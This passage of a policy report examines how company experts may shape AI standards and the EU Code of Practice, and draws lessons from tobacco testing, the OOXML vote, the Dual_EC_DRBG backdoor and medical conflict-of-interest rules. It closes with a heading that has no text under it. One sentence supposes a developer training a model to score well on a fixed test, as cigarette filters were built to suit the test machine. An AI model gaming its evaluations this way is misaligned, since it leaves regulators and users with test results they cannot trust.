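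Showing that companies had weakened 42001 would require evidence such as an earlier draft that gave more protection to the people affected, and a company's request to remove that protection. Corporate Europe Observatory's source said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until the issue came up in JTC 21. Perhaps SC 42 had too few people who would have noticed the problem. But as far as the source knew, company experts there did not have to defeat an objection to the definition.

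The push to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe failed because the standard did not match EU law, despite Microsoft's editor and the support of other large companies. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, aligning with international standards where it could and departing from them where it had to. This produced a separate standard, EN 18286.

Companies may still have gained from the dispute, which Corporate Europe Observatory says delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies late standards as a key reason the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed. Some of the campaign group's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, but this is speculation. A company that sincerely wanted 42001 would have behaved in the same way, and adopting an existing standard would have been faster than writing a new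 one.

### What changed in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice offers better evidence about changes, because the Commission published three drafts as well as the final text, and several participants published their comments. However, the chairs warned in the second draft that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet addressed them, and that they might later remove feedback they had included (European Commission).

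The largest changes that critics complained about came between the second draft, in December 2024, and the third, in March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the drafts with confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, also criticized the third draft, as did Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in its publication *EU AI Act*.

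| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Who wanted what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | An optional risk "for potential consideration" | Google and Microsoft had asked for this change |
| External evaluation | Stricter, according to WITNESS | Exemptions based on in-house expertise or on tests of "similarly safe" models | Companies had resisted external evaluation; WITNESS objected to the exemptions |
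| Copyright in datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Google and Microsoft had objected to the second draft |
| Sharing evaluation results | Encouraged, except for smaller companies | Discouraged | Hugging Face objected to the change |

The best-documented case of possible company influence on an AI requirement concerns the risk of discrimination. Google and Microsoft, which had an interest in a shorter list of compulsory risks, asked for this risk to become optional, and it was optional in the next draft. Companies then had to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

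The final Code kept the substance of the change. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The appendix that lists these risks still includes fundamental rights among five broader kinds of risk, but the list itself barely mentions those rights.

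There are at least two other possible explanations for the change. First, the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Because a fairly simple system can discriminate against job applicants, a lawyer could conclude, without any prompting from Google, that discrimination did not fit the definition. Second, the chairs may have agreed with the narrower view on its merits. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. Some of the specialists in that dispute had no commercial reason to prefer either side.

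In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text and on adding essential details. Simplification might explain a shorter list of risks, but it does not explain why discrimination was the one removed. The US government's letter against the Code could not have caused this change, because it arrived in April 2025, after the third draft had come out.

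The evidence is also selective because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl highlighted requests that the chairs seemed to have granted. Five granted requests would be much weaker evidence of influence if Google and Microsoft had made 40 requests than if they had made six. A fair test would record the outcome of every request in the companies' papers, then do the same for civil society's requests. The two campaign groups did not publish such a tally.

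ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, complained that the drafts were watering it down. Their letter is good evidence that the text had moved away from what they thought they had agreed, but weaker evidence about who was responsible for the change.

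Companies seem to have obtained less than they wanted on external evaluation. The Code's first draft provided for risk assessments by independent experts. The third draft still called for companies that release models with systemic risk to use external evaluators, according to techUK (2025), a British technology trade association. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies continued to complain about "burdensome" external risk assessments. The final Code also provides for independent external evaluation.

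The exemptions in the third draft may have been a concession to the industry. The exemption for models very similar to one that outsiders have just tested and found safe is easy to defend, because testing the new model may waste the time of scarce evaluators. The exemption for companies with enough expertise is much harder to justify, and WITNESS had good reason to object to it, because skill does not make a company independent of its own product. The published comments show that companies disliked external evaluation, but not that any of them proposed this exemption, so the evidence that the draft matched a company's proposal is weaker than in the case of discrimination.

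A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that companies had fought harder over copyright than over anything else. Google and Microsoft argued that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced several firm duties, including a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright, with "reasonable efforts", a change that closely matches the two companies' complaint.

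The companies did not get everything they wanted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that signatories of the final Code promise not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers, and to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy. These commitments restrict how developers collect training data, which is central to their business.

Hugging Face wanted more disclosure than the third draft offered, arguing that an open exchange of evaluation results helps the whole field improve safety. It regretted that the chairs no longer encouraged larger companies to share their results. Such sharing also suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models and data, but a proposal that serves a company can still improve the text.

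Companies and campaigners sometimes made the same complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, objected that the third draft had drastically cut transparency duties (CAIDP). Hugging Face also thought the cuts went too far, although it had considered some of the duties redundant for open models without systemic risk. Simply counting how often the chairs agreed with "industry" would miss these differences.

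By the end, industry groups were calling the Code too restrictive, while civil society thought its drafters had deferred too much to companies. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the Code was balanced, because each side had a reason to complain whatever the Code contained. The Commission could still revise it or interpret it more generously.

The last changes are the hardest to trace because there was no public draft between March and July 2025. In June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati alleged in Tech Policy Press that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. If so, those companies had an opportunity that others lacked to influence the final text.

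### Tracing a comment into a standard

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed company comments through successive drafts of an AI standard and established which ones changed a requirement. Gornet observed the drafting most directly, because she attended Working Group 4's meetings as well as interviewing experts, but she aimed to describe how the system works, not to trace individual clauses.

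Much of the material needed to show whether company experts have changed AI requirements exists, but outsiders cannot see it. JTC 21 has the 1,288 comments on the draft of EN 18286 and the project editor's proposed answers. One of Gornet's interviewees said that most JTC 21 working groups now ask experts to display their employer during meetings, which allows minute-takers to record it.

With access to these records, a researcher could find every comment asking to turn a requirement into a recommendation, sort the comments by the interest behind them, and compare how often the editors accepted each group's requests. A higher acceptance rate for companies would suggest influence, but companies might also write better comments, since they employ people who know the drafting rules and the technology. The most useful cases would be those in which only companies asked for a weaker clause, other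 experts gave reasons against it, and the Commission had not requested the change. If the editors repeatedly accepted such requests without a technical explanation, it would be hard to argue that the text would have changed anyway.

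## Evidence from tobacco, software, cryptography and medical standards

Some older fields are easier to study than AI standards because more of their records are public. American lawsuits made tobacco companies' files public. A leaked email and a vote count exposed a dispute over a Microsoft file format, and leaks and records requests revealed how a flawed security standard came about. In medicine, researchers have compared hundreds of recommendations from people with and without conflicts of interest.

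The tobacco, software and cryptography cases are well known because something went wrong. They show how an interested party can influence a standard, but not how often this happens.

### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

An ISO committee, TC 126, sets the method laboratories use to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. A machine takes puffs of a fixed volume and duration, and the laboratory analyses what the machine collects. Tobacco companies wanted low readings so they could advertise a brand as "light", and because some governments capped tar.

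The companies worked through CORESTA, a research organisation they dominated. CORESTA developed and tested the methods, then passed them to TC 126 for adoption. In a 1993 letter, an employee of Philip Morris Europe described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and estimated that industry made up about 80 per cent of TC 126. The employee recommended doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. When outside laboratories wanted to join the experiments on hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA proposed to invite them only after it had settled the method.

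Manufacturers put tiny holes in cigarette filters. The test machine draws in air through them, which dilutes the smoke, but smokers cover many of the holes. British American Tobacco sold its Barclay brand as having 1 mg of tar, but the true figure was 5 mg when the filter's air channels were blocked. Rivalry between company experts exposed this flaw in the test, and Philip Morris, a competitor, protested for years. In 1989 the two companies settled the dispute in their own interest by agreeing to support a new test for filters of this kind, and neither had to change its cigarettes.

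The best evidence that a company benefited from a change in the method concerns a European limit of 15 mg of tar. Philip Morris knew by 1988 that the limit was coming. According to a 1993 memo by one of its executives, the company assembled a team from 23 markets to harmonise national testing methods, and the resulting ISO method gave readings about 1 mg lower. Marlboro's measured tar fell from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg, although "no product change ever took place".

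The memo establishes the motive and the effect, but it is weaker evidence that Philip Morris caused the change. National methods gave results that differed by about 10 per cent, so any common method would have changed some countries' readings. The industry also did not invent the underlying problem. The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, had adopted a similar machine test in the 1960s, while warning that it did not measure what a smoker inhales.

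Legal settlements in the United States made the companies' internal papers public decades after TC 126 began work. Laboratories still use the machine standard. *Analysis of nicotine, tar, carbon monoxide, total particulate matter, water* used it in 2026 for cigarettes from India and Myanmar.

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, could likewise propose to SC 42 a test that its members had already designed, and the committee would then start from their choices. Nothing suggests that MLCommons has behaved like CORESTA. A developer could also train a model to do well on a fixed test, much as cigarette manufacturers designed filters to suit the smoking machine.

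The comparison has limits. Health groups had largely ignored TC 126, but consumer groups and trade unions take part in AI standards work, and the Commission reviews the European texts.

### Microsoft's partners and the Swedish vote

Microsoft Office saves documents in a format called Office Open XML, or OOXML. Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt it, partly because ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, and some public bodies preferred open standards. Critics, including Google, objected that OOXML files could contain closed Microsoft objects that would be hard for other companies' software to read. The national bodies in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, first voted on the proposal in September 2007.

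A working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) discussed OOXML for six months, and most members expected to reject it. Any organisation could join the group for a fee of about 17,000 kronor, then roughly $2,500. Shortly before the vote on 27 August, Microsoft business partners joined. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) gives the result as 25 votes in favour, six against and three abstentions. According to IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote*, 23 newcomers, all Microsoft partners, voted yes. Without them, the count would have been two in favour and six against.

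The newspaper *Computer Sweden* then revealed an email from Microsoft to its partners. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that the email told partners they were "expected" to join and vote yes, and offered "market assistance" and extra support in return. A Microsoft spokesman said the email should never have gone out and the company did not buy votes. Microsoft's *Open XML*, a post about the affair, says that only two partners received the email, that the employee who sent it withdrew it within hours, and that it had no effect on the vote.

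That last claim may be true of the email. Even if both recipients voted yes because of it, the result without their votes would still have been 23 to six. But Microsoft also recruited partners openly, which could have changed Sweden's position even if nobody was paid. In EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures*, a senior manager says the company "openly encouraged its partners to participate where they have an interest". IBM, which backed OpenDocument, also had a stake, and an IBM representative walked out in protest.

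SIS annulled the vote on 30 August on the narrower ground that one participant had voted more than once, according to the statement translated in *This Just in* (Schestowitz, 2007). *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (BetaNews, 2007) reports that Sweden would therefore abstain. If every newcomer had voted only once, the result might well have stood.

The proposal failed in September despite Sweden's abstention. Only 53 per cent of the voting P-members supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and 26 per cent of all votes were against. After revisions, it passed in March 2008 with 75 per cent support and 14 per cent against. The Swedish affair does not explain why other countries changed their votes, since the text had changed too.

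The same could happen on a national AI committee that sells seats to anyone, as Denmark's does: a developer could encourage its customers and partners to buy them before an important vote. The incentive is weaker than in 2007, when the vote was for or against adopting one company's format, OOXML. A draft AI standard contains many clauses and affects many companies, so joining the working group early is probably more useful to a developer than recruiting many voters late.

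### A random number generator with a probable back door

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications but also intercepts foreign ones. The NSA therefore had an interest in a generator whose output it alone could predict.

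The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round, the generator does two things:

- It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
- It calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

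Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can reconstruct *sQ* from an output by trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the 16 binary digits the generator omits. They then multiply *sQ* by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the result reveals the next secret number and with it every later output. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes tests in which researchers substituted points whose *d* they knew. The attack on one widely sold software library took a small computing cluster less than three seconds.

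The generator entered the standards through several committees, and people raised doubts along the way:

1. **2003.** An American industry committee, X9, added the NSA's generator to its draft. The United States also objected to the whole of ISO's separate draft on random numbers and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the generator. ISO published a standard containing it in 2005.
2. **October 2004.** John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that someone could generate *Q* in a more open way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.
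3. **2005.** X9 and NIST learned of the possible back door. The NSA said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to qualify for certification. NIST added instructions for making other points, but certified only products that used the NSA's.
4. **Early 2006.** Outside researchers showed that the output was not properly random. Discarding more digits would have fixed this and, as it turned out, closed the back door. The NSA argued that no fix was necessary, and NIST published the standard in June without one.

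Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, but NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to weaken commercial encryption. Within days, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using the generator. NIST (2014) removed it from a draft revision after its own evaluation and a loss of public confidence, and the final revision followed in 2015. Records requests and a review of NIST's procedures revealed the emails and the drafting history.

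Nobody has published the value of *d*, so the proof is incomplete. In his assessment for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the computer scientist Edward Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, but he believed that NIST had acted in good faith. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time and deferred to the NSA, which had many. Felten added that committees often accept a proposal from one strong-willed member if it seems harmless. A NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one.

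Of the three cases, this one bears most directly on AI drafting at NIST, which may depend on developers' knowledge of advanced models as it once depended on the NSA's mathematics. If a developer's researcher proposes a pass mark for a safety test and nobody at NIST can judge it, good faith will not protect the result. Naming the researcher's employer would not be enough either, because NIST knew who had supplied the points. The public did not, since the standard listed only NIST authors. (NIST told the reviewers in 2014 that it would now acknowledge the NSA's contributions.)

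A back door in a cryptography standard works only while it stays secret, but anyone who reads an AI standard can see that a test is optional. The NSA also had a legal right to be consulted and could classify its reasons. A company can call its evidence confidential, but a committee can reject a proposal submitted without evidence.

### Conflicts of interest in medical recommendations

In medicine, by contrast, researchers can count how often people with and without ties to drug companies recommend drugs. The 2020 Cochrane review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* included 21 studies. They covered 106 clinical guidelines, 1,809 reports from committees that advise drug regulators and similar bodies, 340 opinion pieces and 497 narrative reviews, which summarise research without a systematic search. The same team reported further results in the BMJ, a medical journal,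 in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020).

The reviewers calculated a relative risk, which compares how often documents with and without conflicts of interest favoured a drug or device. A value of 1 means no difference. If half of the guidelines without conflicts were favourable, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63 per cent of those with conflicts were. Some studies lacked usable data, so the calculations cover fewer documents than the full review.

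| What the reviewers compared | Number | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four kinds of document together | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

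A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for guidelines runs from slightly fewer favourable recommendations from conflicted authors to 69 per cent more, and it includes 1, which means no difference. The 86 guidelines were too few to settle whether conflicts affect recommendations, so the result does not show that conflicts are harmless.

All four estimates are in the same direction, and the combined interval excludes 1. The reviewers concluded that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations. But they had not planned the combined analysis in advance, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives more weight to the interval for guidelines and calls the extent of the influence uncertain.

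Even a precise association would not prove that money changed anyone's mind. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as the drug or the patients. An effective drug may attract favourable recommendations and also lead its maker to hire many of the leading specialists. Poor disclosure, on the other hand, may have led some studies to understate the difference. Eleven of the 21 relied on authors' own statements, so they may have counted conflicted authors as having no conflicts. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts among 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines, but only one of the guidelines disclosed any.

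Individual panels also do not always follow the pattern. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* examined votes on a Japanese gout guideline. On one question, two of the 18 members without conflicts supported drug treatment, but none of the eight with conflicts did. Eight people are too few to refute the larger studies, but their votes are a reminder that a tie to a company does not reveal how someone will vote.

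The result on individual votes is probably the most useful for AI committees, because it concerns members of a group who heard the same evidence. It suggests a modest tilt, which could still decide a close vote or matter a good deal if most members share it. The effect could be larger in AI, where many drafters are full-time employees of affected companies, while conflicted doctors more often receive consulting or speaking fees. But doctors on a panel are supposed to judge independently, so colleagues may trust them more than an engineer who openly speaks for industry.

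Interests other than salaries and fees may also matter. In a single study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, though the interval around that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Radiologists earn money from screening, but they may also believe in it. AI safety researchers who want compulsory testing are in a similar position.

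### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but experiments suggest it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in jars they could not examine closely, with suggestions from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

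Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose conflict stayed hidden. According to the researchers, some advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned, and some inflated their figures because they expected the guesser to discount them. The guessers did discount the advice, but too little, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

Other experiments found that disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce trust in an adviser but increase the pressure to follow the advice. For example, a patient who refuses a treatment after hearing about the doctor's financial interest may seem to be accusing the doctor of greed.

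*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found further support for both explanations of the exaggeration. It also showed that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) also used coin jars, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. It concluded that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

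*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In some, feedback, penalties or social norms seemed to cancel the harm. Cain and Banker doubt these results apply widely, because disclosure worked best when the experiment made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. An engineer arguing for an employer's position is rarely such a clear case, so colleagues who know the employer still have to work out how much to discount the argument.

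None of these experiments involved a standards committee, where conditions differ in ways that should help. The engineer's colleagues are experts who can ask for data, they will meet the engineer again, and some work for competitors. Unlike the guessers in the experiments, they may use disclosure mainly to see when seven objections come from one employer. But an engineer who has declared an interest could feel freer to promote it, and polite colleagues could ask nothing further once it is declared. The 2011 result suggests that when a company expert proposes weaker wording, the convenor could ask someone without a stake to draft an alternative and show the group both versions.

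## Stricter rules used by other bodies, applied to an AI drafting group

Outside AI standardisation, some bodies limit how many people with conflicts of interest may sit in a group, who may lead it and who may vote. An invented group makes their rules easier to compare. Its 20 members have to draft a clause on whether developers must let outsiders test their models:

- 8 employees of AI companies
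- 4 consultants with AI companies among their clients
- 4 academics, 2 of whom have research grants from AI companies
- 2 people from civil society groups
- 2 government officials

If only the employees count as conflicted, the conflicted share is 40 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent if the consultants also count, and to 70 per cent if the grant holders do too.

The rules come from standards organizations, the European Commission and medical bodies. IEEE, an international association of engineers, develops technical standards such as those for Wi-Fi. ANSI, the American standards institute, sets the conditions for American National Standards. The Commission has one set of rules for the expert groups that advise it and another for the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office mainly on general-purpose models. The medical rules cover panels that write treatment guidelines. Only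 IEEE and ANSI designed their rules for technical standards, so the other rules would need some adapting.

### What members must declare

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, the rules of IEEE's standards arm, would require everyone in the group to name their employer and any other affiliation. An affiliation is any person or organization that supports someone's participation with money or in kind, even indirectly. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual*, members disclose their affiliations at every meeting, and the minutes record them. Anyone who doesn't disclose has no right to vote until they do, and anyone who makes a misleading declaration can lose their membership.

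A consultant's affiliation is normally the client. IEEE SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation* explains that a client counts if it influences the consultant's positions, for instance because future work probably depends on agreeing with the client. The test is sensible, but consultants apply it to themselves. The academics could do the same and decide that a grant for unrelated research does not count.

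IEEE SA does not accept a confidentiality contract as a reason to withhold a client's name, so consultants must get the client's permission or not take part. This is strict but fair, because the group learns only who is paying the consultant, not what the consultant advises.

Applicants to the AI Act's scientific panel had to disclose much more. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required them to list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles, research support and public positions from the past five years. It also required them to list current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. Research support counts even if it went to the applicant's institution, so all four academics might have something to declare. The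 form answers several questions the AI Office had left open a year earlier when it recruited chairs for the Code of Practice, such as whether a departmental grant or a former job counts.

The Commission publishes panel members' CVs and declarations. Some drafters would dislike this, particularly if it revealed a relative's finances, and those working on a disputed clause could face abuse. The Commission tries to keep the forms out of search results. In its expert groups, it can also withhold a member's name if publishing it would endanger them. A standards body could publish drafters' employers, clients and funders but share family details only with the officials who check for conflicts.

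Under the European Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), individuals who are supposed to act independently must declare their interests when they apply. Companies, consultancies, universities and campaign groups can join as organisations, and their representatives declare nothing because their interest is already public. The eight employees could therefore represent their companies without a declaration, while an academic appointed as an individual would have to submit one. The organisations must be in the EU's lobbying register, and the Commission publishes the interest that each one represents.

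This weakens the Commission's argument to the Ombudsman that its expert-group rules would force AI companies out of JTC 21. Under those rules, companies can take part if they sit openly as companies, so the argument holds only if JTC 21's experts count as independent individuals. CEN and CENELEC appoint them "in a personal capacity", but could drop that label for company experts.

Medical panels often ask members to explain their conflicts of interest as well as list them. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), an American report that many medical bodies cite, recommends that each member explain how a conflict could affect particular recommendations. In the AI group, an engineer would have to tell colleagues that the employer would pay for the tests in the clause. I.M. Matters (2015) summarises similar international principles, under which members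 update their declarations at each meeting.

Somebody also has to check what people declare. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* describes a study of doctors who wrote 20 guidelines published in 2020. The study found that 37 per cent had declared no financial conflicts although companies had paid them. Such omissions are easier to find in American medicine because the government publishes drug companies' payments to doctors. No comparable register seems to exist for AI, so checkers would have to rely on CVs, publications and funding statements.

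Checking declarations takes little work for a small group. Even at a full day per person, one official could check 20 declarations in about a month. In the Commission's expert groups, officials in the unit that runs the group check the declarations. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that every department has at least one coordinator to support these groups. In a committee as large as JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC could begin with the convenors and editors, who have the most influence over the text.

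### How many conflicted members a group may have

Under the usual limits in ANSI (2025), no category of interest should make up more than a third of a group that deals with safety standards, or a majority of any other group. The limits apply to the body that votes on the standard, so the example assumes that the same 20 people draft and vote. A clause on external testing almost certainly concerns safety, so at most six of them could come from one category. ANSI normally classifies consultants by the employer or sponsor they represent, and members must disclose outside funding that might change their category.

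The Institute of Medicine recommends that panels avoid members with conflicts of interest whenever possible and always keep them in the minority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a stricter rule for the scientific panel, whose members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

IEEE sets no numerical limit but forbids dominance, which includes having enough influence to shut out other views or delay the work. The European Commission only has to seek balance in its expert groups "as far as possible". The European Ombudsman had suggested making balance an absolute requirement, but the Commission did not adopt the suggestion.

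| Rule | Employees only: 8 (40%) | With consultants: 12 (60%) | With grant holders too: 14 (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE: no dominance | Passes unless someone dominates | Passes unless someone dominates | Passes unless someone dominates |
| ANSI, safety standards: at most a third | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ANSI, other standards: no majority | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Commission expert groups: balance "as far as possible" | Breaks no fixed limit | Breaks no fixed limit | Breaks no fixed limit |
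| Scientific panel: no current ties to AI providers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Institute of Medicine: conflicted members in the minority | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The definition of a conflict can matter as much as the limit on conflicted members. ANSI requires the organisers of an unbalanced group to look for more members from other categories, but does not expel anyone. To reduce its conflicted share to a third, this group would need four extra members if only employees count as conflicted, 16 if consultants count too, and 22 if grant holders do as well. To meet the medical rule without recruiting anyone, it would have to remove no members under the narrowest definition, five under the middle one and nine under the broadest.

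The Institute of Medicine counts both consulting and company-funded research as conflicts, so by its definition 70 per cent of the group has a conflict. It also recognises intellectual conflicts, which can arise when a recommendation would fundamentally help or harm someone's work. If the other two academics evaluate models for a living and the civil society members campaign for compulsory testing, 18 of the 20 members, everyone except the officials, could count as conflicted. It is better to have members declare these intellectual interests than to count them towards the group's share of conflicted members.

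Limits on conflicted members are hard to keep. Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, compared medical organisations' rules with the panels they appointed. Of the 16 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 12 broke the rule in at least one of the guidelines examined. Some of these breaches may be less serious than they sound, because the researchers counted every conflict that authors disclosed, including those the organisation considered irrelevant. The rules may also need revision. *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* surveyed American guideline staff who had found the 2011 standards hard to follow. Most respondents wanted the standards updated, and conflicts of interest were among the main areas for revision.

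ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing, and it can approve a different definition of balance. Some standards bodies keep the one-third limit. AARST (2026), an American association of radon specialists, applies it to each committee responsible for a standard, though its rule uses "should", not "shall". NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) makes ANSI's requirements binding on its information technology laboratory when it develops American National Standards, but not when NIST issues voluntary guidance.

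Companies could also try to get around a limit by changing how the group classifies people. If five of the eight employees came from developers and three from firms that build products on other companies' models, the organisers could classify the five as producers and the three as users, and neither category would exceed a third. The split might be legitimate, since a firm that buys models may want more testing than a firm that sells them. ANSI recognises both categories but forbids organisers from creating categories to avoid the balance requirement.

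A developer that already has a seat could also pay a consultant to take another. In IEEE working groups whose members are organisations, each voting organisation must declare that it does not know of another member representing its interests, and that it is not knowingly funding anyone else's participation to influence the vote. The scientific panel's ban on contracts with AI providers may not cover a consultant whose only contract is with a consultancy hired by the developer. The declaration form should still reveal the connection, since it covers work for consultancies and anything else that could undermine the applicant's independence.

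Public bodies can tighten their rules on consultants without first proving misconduct. The Good Lobby (2026) reports that the European Chemicals Agency tightened its rules after four campaign groups, including The Good Lobby itself, complained about the agency's use of the consultancy Ramboll. The agency maintains that nobody did anything wrong.

### Who loses a vote

Some medical panels let experts with conflicts of interest join the discussion but not vote. According to the Institute of Medicine, two American heart organisations allowed half of a panel to have company ties, but barred those members from voting on relevant recommendations. The same ban in the AI group would leave 12, 8 or 6 voters, depending on the definition. With six voters, the two remaining academics, the two civil society members and the two officials would decide the clause. Developers could fairly ask why academics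 who might be paid to run the tests should keep their votes.

Voting bans are not universal even in medicine. Brems and colleagues found them in 14 of the 36 policies they examined.

Banning conflicted members from voting would have little effect in an ISO or CEN working group, which decides by consensus. A 2026 dental guideline, *Deep caries management*, offers a way to adapt the ban. Its organisers left out conflicted participants when they calculated whether the panel agreed. The convenor of an AI group could likewise ask whether anyone without a conflict still opposed a clause. If seven colleagues from one company objected, as one JTC 21 expert described, the group would still have to consider their arguments, but their numbers would not block consensus.

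IEEE leaves everyone's vote in place unless someone dominates the group. If its standards board finds that one company dominates, the default remedy is to combine the votes of everyone affiliated with that company into one. If five of the eight employees worked for the same developer and the board made that finding, company employees would have 4 votes out of 16 instead of 8 out of 20. This would limit the influence of colleagues who vote as a bloc, but would do less about eight companies that independently want the same lenient clause. IEEE also prohibits dominance by a category of interest, so the board could act in that case too, but dominance by eight competitors would be harder to show than dominance by one employer.

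Medical bodies also restrict who may lead. The Institute of Medicine recommends that no chair or co-chair have a conflict. The *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* describes a rule that chairs must have no financial ties to affected companies from six months before their appointment until a year after publication. Under this rule, a chair of the Code of Practice could not have joined a developer until a year after the Code came out. The principles that I.M. Matters summarises allow a chair with conflicts if nobody suitable is free of them, but then a co-chair without conflicts has to lead.

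Competition law also affects these choices. Competitors who decide together which tests developers must buy could face accusations of collusion. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces balance rules partly to antitrust law. But a company that lost its vote while a rival kept one might complain that it was unfairly excluded. An AI group could reduce that risk by applying the same rule to every business with a stake in the clause, including testing firms.

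| Rules | Who must declare | Who cannot vote | How companies supply facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | All 20 | Nobody, but a dominant company's votes may be combined | As full members |
| ANSI | All 20 | Nobody | As full members |
| Commission expert groups | Members who sit as independent individuals | Those individuals, if officials find a conflict and restrict them | As member organisations or invited experts |
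| Scientific panel | All applicants | Employees and consultants with provider contracts, who cannot join; possibly grant holders | In hearings and replies to formal requests |
| Medical panels that ban conflicted votes | All 20 | 8, 12 or 14 members | As advisers and reviewers |

### How excluded experts can still supply facts

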